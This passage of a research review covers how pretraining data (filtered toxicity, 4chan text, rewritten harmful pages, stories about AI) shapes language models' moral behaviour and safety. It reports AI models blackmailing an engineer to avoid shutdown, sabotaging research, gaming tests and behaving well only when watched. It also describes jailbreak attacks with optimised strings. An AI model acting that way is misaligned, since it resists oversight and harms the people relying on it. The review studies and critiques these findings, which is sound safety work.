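These replies show only that children could learn the distinctions, not that they do. Mikhail and Nichols collaborated on the experiment with the barns, but its youngest participants were already four, so it can't settle their disagreement. The disagreement still matters for curation. If Nichols is right, children learn from plentiful evidence, which consists largely of adults' objections, and they would do much worse without those objections. If Mikhail is right, children's success with little evidence is a poor guide to language models, which don't inherit human genes.

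### Learning from people and learning about them

Exposure to a wrong and exposure to an objection to it involve different kinds of learning. Heyes distinguishes learning *from* other people, in which a learner acquires a competence because someone else already has it, from learning *about* them, in which other people are only the subject matter. A child learns to recognise faces by looking at them, and would learn just as well if the people she looked at couldn't recognise anybody. But she can't learn to read aloud by listening to people who can't read, because that skill has to come from someone who has it.

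A child who sees someone do wrong can learn a fact about people, a moral standard, or both. When Ben grabs the truck from Ana and she cries, Leo learns that losing a toy this way upsets her. He can learn this even if Ana has no idea of property. If the teacher winces because she thinks grabbing is wrong, Leo can also learn a norm that she already holds.

The teacher doesn't have to intend to teach. Heyes says that morality can "leak" from people through emotional reactions and choice of words. A reporter who writes that a man "fleeced" his aunt, rather than "received funds from" her, passes on a judgement. Text is full of such judgements, and a curator who removes every account of fraud removes the judgements in those accounts along with the facts about what fraud does to people. If the curator keeps only the rule "don't defraud people", a model can still learn from whoever wrote it, but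 it learns very little about victims.

People also convey things they would not choose to teach. Heyes describes a study in which parents talked about a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents were equally likely to say that characters should help members of their own group and members of another group, but they mentioned fairness more often when the recipient belonged to the character's own group. They were probably unaware of this difference, which may help explain why children that age think they owe more to their own group.

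### A learner that isn't looking for rules

The adults on Partington's island knew that there was a rule to find, and the model of their reasoning included only two hypotheses. Pretraining only trains a language model to predict the next token. If nobody in its corpus ever poisons a well, the model can predict the text well by treating well-poisoning as rare, without representing it as forbidden.

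When a corpus includes both wrongdoing and people's objections to it, a model will predict the objections better if it can tell which acts provoke them. Training on that corpus may therefore teach the model the rule, or at least what people say when someone breaks it. The size principle doesn't address whether the model also applies the rule to its own behaviour.

Heyes complains that researchers on moral learning do too much modelling and collect too little data on what children experience. Calculations like those above show only what a learner could infer if it reasoned in a certain way. It is easier to check what a language model has been exposed to, because developers have a record of the training text and can change it. May suggests that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, this might count as evidence against Nichols's account.

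## Pretraining experiments that remove, keep or rewrite harmful text

A developer can train the same model twice on different text, a comparison that is impossible with a child's upbringing. Since 2023 several groups have done this with small language models, varying the amount of harmful text in the training data, its form and the stage of training at which it was used. Models trained on less of this text usually produced less of it. They were also worse at recognising it, and in some tests they complied with harmful requests more often.

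### Toxicity filters and recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on text filtered for toxicity. They deleted every document that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective, a program that rates from 0 to 1 how likely text is to be profane, insulting or threatening. The strictest threshold left 61% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

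The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The filtered models did worse at recognition even after Longpre and colleagues gave every model extra training on labelled examples of offensive or hateful language. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data from which a filter had removed the least toxic documents.

Some of this may have little to do with toxicity. The heavily filtered models had fewer documents to learn from, and they also did worse at answering ordinary questions. Perspective also flags text that isn't abusive. In the Pile, another large corpus, Perspective rated books as the most toxic kind of text, though they were also some of the best written, so a filter meant to remove insults also removes novels.

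Longpre and colleagues also removed whole kinds of text from the Pile, which helps to separate these explanations. Removing books, 7% of the corpus, lowered the average recognition score by 1.3%. Removing academic papers, 13% of the corpus, made no difference. The amount of text removed therefore can't explain the drop. But the model without books was also worse at ordinary questions, so the drop may be due to the loss of good writing as much as the loss of bad language. The drop was also small, with scores of 83 to 90 out of 100 on the recognition tests without books, compared with 84 to 91 for the full corpus.

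### Adding text from 4chan

If training on toxic text helps a model recognize toxicity, a developer might be able to use that recognition to make the model less toxic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training models with one billion parameters on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions on posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, in steps of five percentage points.

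Li and colleagues gave the models passages to continue, many of them hostile to minorities, and used Perspective to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. As one would expect, the model trained on 10% 4chan data scored higher, averaging 49.5 against 41.4 for the clean model.

Li and colleagues then steered both models by changing their activations, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally. They looked for a direction in these numbers along which toxic and harmless text differ, then pushed the activations away from the toxic end while the model wrote. They did this in the 30 parts of each network where the activations tracked toxicity most accurately.

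| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Even weak steering made the 4chan model much less toxic than the clean model. But steering also makes models less fluent, and strong steering harmed the 4chan model more. The table shows each model's loss on ordinary web text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Under strong steering, that probability typically fell by about 24% in the clean model and 46% in the 4chan model.

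It is therefore fairer to compare the models at a similar loss of fluency than at the same steering strength. Medium steering reduced the 4chan model's fluency about as much as strong steering reduced the clean model's, and the 4chan model was still far less toxic (8.2 against 19.8). On a second test, which used sentence openings chosen to elicit toxic text, the same two settings gave toxicity scores of 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean one, so the 4chan model's advantage at that level of fluency depends on the test.

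Most developers don't use steering to correct their models, so it matters whether more common methods also work better on models pretrained with 4chan text. After preference training, a standard part of post-training, the clean model scored 38.9 and the 10% model scored 27.5. Training on example conversations helped much less, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. Instructing the models to be respectful gave scores of 32.1 and 29.1.

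Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then began to rise, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, toxicity was lowest at 15%. Li and colleagues warn against treating 10% as a general rule, since the best share probably depends on the size of the model and the corpus.

They also attacked the models with a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it worked 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. They used only 200 requests, so the 7.5-point gap between the models could easily be due to chance.

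Much of 4chan presumably consists of abuse that nobody rebukes. The models seem to have learned from it what abuse looks like, but not to avoid it. The disapproval came from researchers, who used texts labelled as toxic to find the direction for toxicity and then pushed the models away from it. A developer who added 4chan and skipped that step would have a model that recognised abuse better but was also more abusive.

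### Why more abuse might make abuse easier to remove

Li and colleagues base their explanation on a theory called superposition. A network often has to represent more features of a text than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If the direction for abuse overlapped with the one for sports news, pushing a model away from abuse would also disturb what it wrote about football.

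They define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature. The overlap between features *i* and *j* is |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, where *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are their directions, written as vectors of length 1. This is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. A feature whose closest neighbour is 60 degrees away has an entanglement of 0.5.

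To see what affects entanglement, they trained a tiny network on sequences of symbols generated by three different rules. The sequences had 12 features, but the network had only four dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable. Even with the features spread as evenly as possible, their average entanglement could not fall below 0.43, and in practice it was around 0.8. When one rule supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled than the rest. As they added data from that rule, its features' entanglement fell towards the average.

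By analogy, a model that has read very little abuse would have no clear direction for it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the larger models' activations. Probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in a model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, and more parts of the network tracked toxicity very accurately. This fits the explanation, but probe accuracy is not the same as entanglement.

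The theory of superposition has also been disputed. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for it, which was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames flaws in that network's design and weak tools for studying it, and thinks that people can now understand most neurons in much larger models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and others have already disputed it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and reported that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to process each token, but more neurons in total.

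The 4chan models were easier to steer even if Cammarata is right, but Li and colleagues would then need another explanation. Perhaps a model trained to predict a lot of abuse gets better at keeping track of it. The 4chan models were also trained on more text, because Li and colleagues added 4chan to a fixed amount of C4. Extra text of any kind seems unlikely to make toxicity in particular so much easier to remove, but a model with 10% more harmless text would have been a useful comparison.

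### From raw web pages to moral lessons

Raw 4chan text is a crude way to teach a model about wrongdoing, because it contains abuse without any explanation of what is wrong with it. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on five versions of a corpus to compare raw harmful text with harmful text that had explanations added.

The first version was the raw corpus. The second contained only web pages with a harm score of 0, the safest on a scale from 0 to 5.

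To make the third version, they had Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3. The rewritten pages took forms such as podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between friends, mostly aimed at middle-school children. Early attempts produced bland summaries that left out important facts. The rewrites improved when the researchers asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud and in which every sentence would be safe even out of context.

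They didn't try to preserve pages with scores of 4 or 5 in this way. The fourth version added the refusal dialogues based on such pages, and the fifth added the articles with moral lessons. In their scoring instructions, a sample text that calls for overthrowing the government because everyone in it is corrupt gets a 4. A page like that might become a dialogue in which a user asks for help planning a violent uprising. The assistant would decline without insulting the user, explain the danger and perhaps suggest a lawful way to campaign. The matching article might explain to a general reader why political violence is wrong.

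All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. The researchers gave them a little more training on school mathematics and then tested whether the refusals lasted.

| Training text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
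| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Deleting harmful pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Adding rewritten pages lowered the compliance rate by 10.2 points, adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding moral lessons lowered it by another 5.1. Moral lessons therefore brought the smallest gain, although Maini and colleagues write that they brought the largest. The version with moral lessons was the safest because it also contained the rewritten pages and refusals.

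The effect of the refusal dialogues is the least surprising, because they closely resemble the test, in which someone asks for help with something harmful and the model should say no. The effect of the rewritten pages is more surprising. They mostly explain harmful subjects without showing how to refuse a request, yet the model trained on them learned refusals that held up better under the mathematical procedure.

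Before training on mathematics, a model trained on raw text and one put through the whole programme both complied with almost no harmful requests, so a developer who tested only at that stage would have thought them equally safe. Ordinary post-training was enough to teach a model to refuse, but the refusals lasted better when pretraining had prepared the model for that training.

The tag for unsafe content gave a similar result. When Maini and colleagues inserted it during pretraining and used their search procedure to avoid text that the tag was likely to follow, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tag only in fine-tuning.

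### Harmful material early, late or never

A developer must also decide when in pretraining to introduce such material. Sam and colleagues introduced the same rewritten pages and refusals, with and without tags, from the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or not at all.

Under ordinary decoding, where a model picks each token at random from the most likely ones, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The base models that started on the harm-related material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and this remained roughly true after post-training. After the models were also trained on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best.

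With the search procedure, the safest base model was instead the one trained on tagged material from the start. However, the models that started at 20% or 60% were much better at resisting an attack that used specially optimised strings of characters.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish safe from harmful web pages using the activations in each model's last layer. The probes worked best on models trained on harm-related material from the beginning, especially if it was tagged. Yet these models were often not the safest under ordinary decoding. The separation may count as a sort of recognition, but it didn't reliably improve the models' behavior until the search procedure used it, much as the 4chan models had to be steered.

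The researchers hypothesize that a model benefits from learning language and general facts first, because if lessons about safety come too early, it may learn shallow rules that later training easily removes.

Models that started on the new material later also trained on less of it. A model that started 60% of the way through training had only 240 billion tokens left, compared with 600 billion for a model that started at the beginning. The models that started at the beginning got the most new material but often weren't the safest. This suggests that timing matters as well as quantity, although too much of the material could also make a model less safe.

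### What the safe-only models had and hadn't read

These experiments make a good case against only deleting harmful text. It is less clear that the deleted text would have helped because it described wrongdoing, rather than for some other reason.

The pages rated safest leave out much more than wrongdoing. Maini and colleagues told raters to give a score of 1 to pages that use words such as "damn" or mention alcohol or a mild romance, and a score of 2 to pages that briefly mention political or religious beliefs. Their chosen raters also tended to score harmless pages above 0. One model that they tried as a rater gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation, because the article jokingly called the sun a "massive glowing ball". A model trained only on pages with a score of 0 therefore misses a good deal of ordinary life, which might be why it responds badly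 to unusual requests.

Tests of general ability gave mixed results. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, deleting the less safe pages hardly changed the average score on nine standard tests (42.7% against 42.8%), so the model was no less capable overall. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the safe-only model answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, while the model trained on rewritten material from the start answered 12.7%. The rewritten pages evidently contained useful facts as well as warnings.

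The safe-only models were also exposed to some harmful content, because their post-training included harmful requests with refusals. The experiments therefore show what happens when most of a model's exposure to wrongdoing comes late in training, with little preparation.

Sam and colleagues compared safe-only text with safe text plus rewritten pages and refusals, but didn't include a model trained on the raw corpus. Their results therefore show that explaining harm is better than leaving it out, but not that including raw harmful text is. The main evidence that deleting harmful text makes a model comply more often than leaving it in is the five-point difference in Maini and colleagues' experiment. All five researchers on the later study had also worked on the earlier one, so it would help if another team replicated the difference with its own models.

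Rewritten pages could also help because of their explanations rather than the wrongs they describe. A developer could test this by instead adding the same number of articles that explain why honesty and kindness matter without describing anyone behaving badly. If those articles helped less than the rewritten pages, that would be much better evidence that models benefit from training on descriptions of wrongdoing.

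The tests in these experiments cover only part of moral competence. Maini and colleagues gave their model 300 harmless requests that looked harmful, and it was at least as helpful as the ordinary model, so it wasn't just refusing whatever sounded alarming. But attack success rates don't show whether the model could judge a difficult case or say what was wrong with a request. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested recognition directly, but only of offensive language, which is a small part of what a morally competent person notices.

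### Larger models and image generators

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear what would happen at a larger scale. A larger model learns more from rare text, so the few harmful pages that get past a filter might be enough to teach it to recognise wrongdoing, which would reduce the disadvantage of safe-only training. But it might also learn bad behaviour from those pages.

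A direct test would pretrain a much larger model once on raw text and once on safe text alone. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) instead investigates whether Maini and colleagues' small model can pass its safety on to other models, including one with eight billion parameters, through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Successful distillation could help developers who can't afford to repeat pretraining, but it wouldn't show whether leaving harmful text out of the larger model's own pretraining would have made that model better or worse.

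Commercial models also provide little evidence about the effects of filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Beam's developers plan to target individual harms more precisely in future filtering. But they combine filtering with separate safety training, so we can't tell from the finished model's behaviour what the filter contributed.

Filtering has a more straightforward benefit for models that generate images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that removing unsafe pictures from the pretraining data of image models with 1.2 and 3.6 billion parameters made the models safer without any consistent loss of quality. This difference from language models makes some sense, because an image generator with no separate means of refusing requests has less use for information about why a picture is harmful.

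The filtered image models still produced some unsafe pictures, apparently by combining elements from safe ones. Fine-tuning on safe, attractive pictures also made every version of the model less safe, as fine-tuning on mathematics did with the language models. Filtering alone therefore did not guarantee safe behavior, even where it helped.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better when the aim was to keep a model ignorant of particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining corpus. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents about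 harmless biology.

They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to such weapons. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore also used a harder set, which left out questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On this set, the unfiltered model scored about 44% and the mildly filtered one 34%, while random guessing would score 25%. On a broad test of knowledge, the two models scored almost the same, at 45.7% and 44.7%.

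The filtered models also resisted learning much of what they had missed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added in post-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, while the filtered models held up for as many as 10,000. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't supply the missing knowledge either, whereas fine-tuning on a little mathematics was enough to weaken refusals in Maini and colleagues' models.

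O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from what the filters were trying to remove. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise, and only a small number of documents contain it. A propensity, such as a tendency to be rude or go along with harmful requests, requires no special facts. A model that has never read a threatening letter can still try to write one if asked, because it has learned how to write letters and what people are afraid of.

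They tested this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on raw text and the other on filtered text. When a prompt included examples of harmful requests followed by answers that complied, the filtered model was much more likely than the raw one to follow the pattern, though it was slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers. These results, from a different team but on the same small models, support the view that filtering does little to improve conduct. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise separates filtering for dangerous capabilities from filtering to influence a model's character, which can include removing stories about AI systems that misbehave.

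The distinction between knowledge and propensities helps reconcile the experiments, but moral competence can involve both, because noticing a wrong can take precise knowledge. If only a small part of the corpus describes how adults groom children, such as by giving presents and asking for secrecy, a filter could remove that knowledge as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge of virology.

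It might be possible to repair such a gap without retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models could use it to answer questions about biology they had never learned. This is a weakness if a developer wants to keep information about weapons from users, but it also means that describing the warning signs of grooming in the prompt might be enough for a model to recognise it. The developer would have to supply that description in advance, because nothing would lead a model that doesn't recognise the signs to look them up.

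## Training on stories and reasoning about how an AI should act

The filtering experiments mostly varied text about what people do to each other. A corpus also contains text about AI systems, from film plots to research papers. This text may influence a model's behaviour more directly, because developers later tell the model that it is an AI.

### Reading about the part one will play

A base model can continue text in almost anyone's voice. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what such an assistant would do based on its training data. That data probably includes descriptions of HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and safety researchers' fears that an AI might deceive its developers. If the model learns from these texts to expect deception from AI assistants, it may deceive people when it plays one. The researchers' warnings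 could then help to cause the behavior they describe, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

Stories about AIs that behave badly are about the kind of thing a language model is. A model trained on them is more like a boy who keeps hearing that boys from his street end up in prison than like a child who reads a murder mystery, since nobody tells that child she is the murderer.

It is unclear whether ordinary web text pushes a model towards good or bad behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that examples of chatbots in web text overwhelmingly show them behaving well. But experts who write about chatbots tend to emphasise their weaknesses, and discussions of future superintelligent AI focus heavily on the risk that it will be misaligned.

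### Models that read different things about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model read ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents that mentioned AI, using a list of terms such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI" and combinations such as "robot" with "kills". Other models read the ordinary text plus documents written for the study, in which an AI faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted. These included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training text.

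The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers want or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether what the models learned carries over to new situations.

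The table shows how often the models chose the bad answer. It includes two models trained on the bad documents only late, either in midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, new questions | After post-training, matched questions | After post-training, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
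| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Good documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Bad documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad documents added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad documents added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

Adding good documents had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, and it worked almost as well on the new questions as on the matched ones. It also lowered the average score on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Adding bad documents throughout training made the base model slightly worse on the matched questions but no worse on the new ones.

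A model that answered at random would choose the bad answer half the time. The 45% rate for the model trained on ordinary web text may therefore reflect random answering as much as a learned association between AI systems and bad behavior. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position in the list. The two models trained on bad documents late in training are better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because they chose the bad answer much more often than chance.

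The filter also removed documents that weren't bad examples. It flagged a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI, for instance. The improvement from 45% to 31% might therefore have little to do with removing stories like HAL's. On a personality test, the filtered base model gave more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think its answers moved closer to chance because it had learned so little about how an AI behaves.

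### Temptations that the AI resists

The good documents often describe a wrong that the AI could have committed. To produce them, Tice and colleagues asked language models to explain why the AI acted as it did and why it would not take the other option. In one document, an AI that reviews code finds a security flaw. It reports the flaw even though doing so will trigger an audit, which might lead people to watch the AI more closely.

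A model that reads about an AI rejecting a wrong act can learn what the act would be, why it might be tempting and why the AI rejected it. This is mild exposure to wrongdoing, since nobody commits the act. If a model reads almost nothing about AI, it learns little about how an AI should behave when the stakes are high. Tice and colleagues think this helps to explain why adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

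A reader of the first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, objected that filtering removes most of the text from which a model could learn whether an AI's action is good or bad. A model that had never read about cheating on its training tasks might be slower to cheat. But if it discovered cheating by itself during reinforcement learning, it would have less basis for recognising the problem and correcting itself.

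Tice and colleagues also added the good documents to the filtered corpus. The base model trained on this mix chose the bad answer only 4% of the time on both sets of questions, but after post-training it was no better than the model that had read good documents along with ordinary text. So a model doesn't seem to need raw stories about AI misbehaviour to do well on this test if it reads about AI systems that consider misbehaving and decide against it. The model trained on the filtered corpus had still read a great deal about human wrongdoing, which the filter wasn't designed to remove.

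It's unclear whether the temptations helped. The researchers could have tested this by cutting the rejected option out of the same documents. Their closest comparison used fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories showed good AI characters, but mostly outside the high-stakes situations in the test. Models trained on them did much worse than models trained on the matched documents.

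A good character who is never seriously tempted may have little to teach. But novels are also mostly plot and scenery, and the matched documents were much closer to the test. Another reader of the first version suspected that this closeness explained much of the documents' success. The results on the new questions show that the model hadn't just memorised answers. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions on similar subjects, so the new ones weren't very far from the training material.

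### Why extra bad stories may have helped

After identical post-training, the model whose earlier training had included bad documents throughout chose the bad answer 27% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 35% for the model whose earlier training had used only ordinary text. Training on millions of extra accounts of AI systems doing things such as deceiving people and grabbing power had apparently made the model better behaved.

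Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about a kind of bad behaviour is easier to correct later, as the models trained on 4chan were. Their figures give this some support. Post-training lowered the rate of bad answers by 22 to 28 percentage points in the three models trained on documents about bad behaviour, but by only 10 points in the model that wasn't, although a higher starting rate also leaves more room for a drop. Only a small part of the post-training data was about safety, and it mostly covered problems such as toxic language and dangerous requests, so it contained little that would directly correct deception or power-seeking.

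Easier correction can't be the whole explanation, because part of the improvement came before post-training. In the model trained on bad documents throughout, the rate fell substantially near the start of midtraining, even though bad documents made up the same share of the text as before. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain the drop.

The two models given bad documents late in training remained worse than the unfiltered model. In the first version of the study, the model trained on bad documents was also given them only in midtraining, and it also remained worse after post-training, at 60% against 46%. So the two versions don't necessarily conflict. But the model given bad documents throughout training also got about ten times as many of them, so it differed in quantity as well as timing.

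The bad documents may also have taught something useful. Both sets were written from the same instructions, so the bad documents had to explain why the AI did not take the good option. Both sets therefore describe a choice between two acts and how those acts differ. A model could learn this difference from either set, and would then need post-training only to learn which act to choose.

Finally, the result might be due to chance. Training one of these models costs about $35,000, and the researchers trained each version only once. Their margins of error reflect changes in the wording and order of the options, not the variation between repeated training runs of the same version. An eight-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence for a surprising conclusion. The drop from 45% to 9% is much harder to attribute to chance.

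### Trying the same documents on a stronger model

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models from 2025. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the good documents, a second on a similar amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then post-trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

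The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, with smaller differences and much better scores overall. But in more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on good documents did better on a test of blackmail, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models worked as agents, with chances to cheat at coding or falsify logs, the three copies did not differ consistently.

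OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make questions about good and bad AI behaviour more salient to the model, whatever the AI in the document does. If so, a model might benefit from reading about temptation even when the character gives in. The result can't be explained by the models becoming easier to correct through safety training, because they had no safety training. OpenAI acknowledges that reading so much about the testing of AI may also have made the models better at noticing tests. In that case, they may have learned to behave well only when it looked as if someone was checking.

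These findings make the drop from 45% to 9% less important. A question with two written answers makes the choice and the options explicit. An agent working through someone's email has to identify both on its own, and the good documents made no reliable difference on that sort of task. The documents also did not protect Tice and colleagues' models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned them on subtly harmful advice.

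### Refusing and explaining the refusal

Anthropic had a practical reason to look for methods that work on agents. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In a typical case, the model reads company emails showing that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair.

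The models did this despite recognising the problem. In one sample of reasoning, the model acknowledged that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, called the matter an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because it could not serve its goal if it no longer existed. The young children did something similar when they said they should share their stickers equally and then didn't.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. Safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model working as an agent. The researchers think that when the model was put in this unfamiliar role, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story would. In a related test where Claude could sabotage cancer research,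 it misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI another name. This fits the explanation, because safety training had been about a character called Claude.

They first generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

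Next, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the example responses, such as to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty. They then deleted these instructions and trained on the responses alone. In the new responses, the assistant still resisted every temptation, but it was more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation, where before it had sometimes just ignored the chance to misbehave. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

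Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good behaviour alone. They may be right, but the two sets of examples probably differed in their actions too. The most successful instructions also told the model to oppose deception, work within the rules and leave final decisions to humans. An assistant that reports a problem openly behaves differently from one that keeps working and says nothing, even if neither commits sabotage. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would have to keep the actions identical and change only the explanations.

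### Advice for someone else's dilemma

In the most efficient examples, which were quite unlike the tests, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. One user designs cyber-defences for a power grid, and staff must approve any measure that affects more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the approval delay, so he asks how far to raise the limit. But the rule exists because an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a number, explains what is at stake on each side and suggests acting automatically only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

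Anthropic made these conversations in six steps:

1. Researchers divided Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the model should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. Claude invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult and fairly serious problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's request.
4. Claude reviewed and improved the request, for instance by removing details that a real user would not give.
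5. Claude answered, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely.

Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Anthropic needed about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests to get the same result, even with the improved reasoning. The advice also improved behaviour in a broader assessment. That improvement matters more because a model can learn to pass one particular test without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

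The final rewriting was the crucial step. Without it, the rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. Leaving out the improvement of the user's request raised it only to 2%. So the model needed to practise giving good advice about dilemmas, not just any advice. Here too, the rewriting may have improved both what Claude recommended and how it explained it.

After this training, the model's reasoning in the blackmail test also changed. In one example, it listed five options, starting with blackmail, which it rejected as manipulative, an invasion of privacy and a way of putting its own survival above proper conduct. It then accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision. The model still considered blackmail, and it could hardly have explained why blackmail was wrong without doing so.

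Evidence suggests that models can also learn broadly good behaviour from rewards. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvement lasted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Explanations may therefore be an efficient way to teach good conduct, but not the only one.

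### The constitution and its stories

Anthropic also tried to change how a model expects AI to behave before teaching it to hold conversations. It trained a base model on imitation blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, and on fictional stories about AI characters who behave well. With a large, carefully made set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (The 22% in the earlier experiment was the average of three tests.) Results kept improving as Anthropic added documents, up to about 350 million tokens.

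None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations, such as ones where the AI has to set a boundary or stay calm while someone criticises it. The narration includes the AI's thoughts, so the model can learn why the character acts as it does. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would be enough.

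In Tice and colleagues' experiments, stories about good AI characters had done poorly. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they showed more of the characters' reasoning, or because its models were more capable and could draw a lesson from a less similar situation. Anthropic also combined its stories with documents that state the principles directly.

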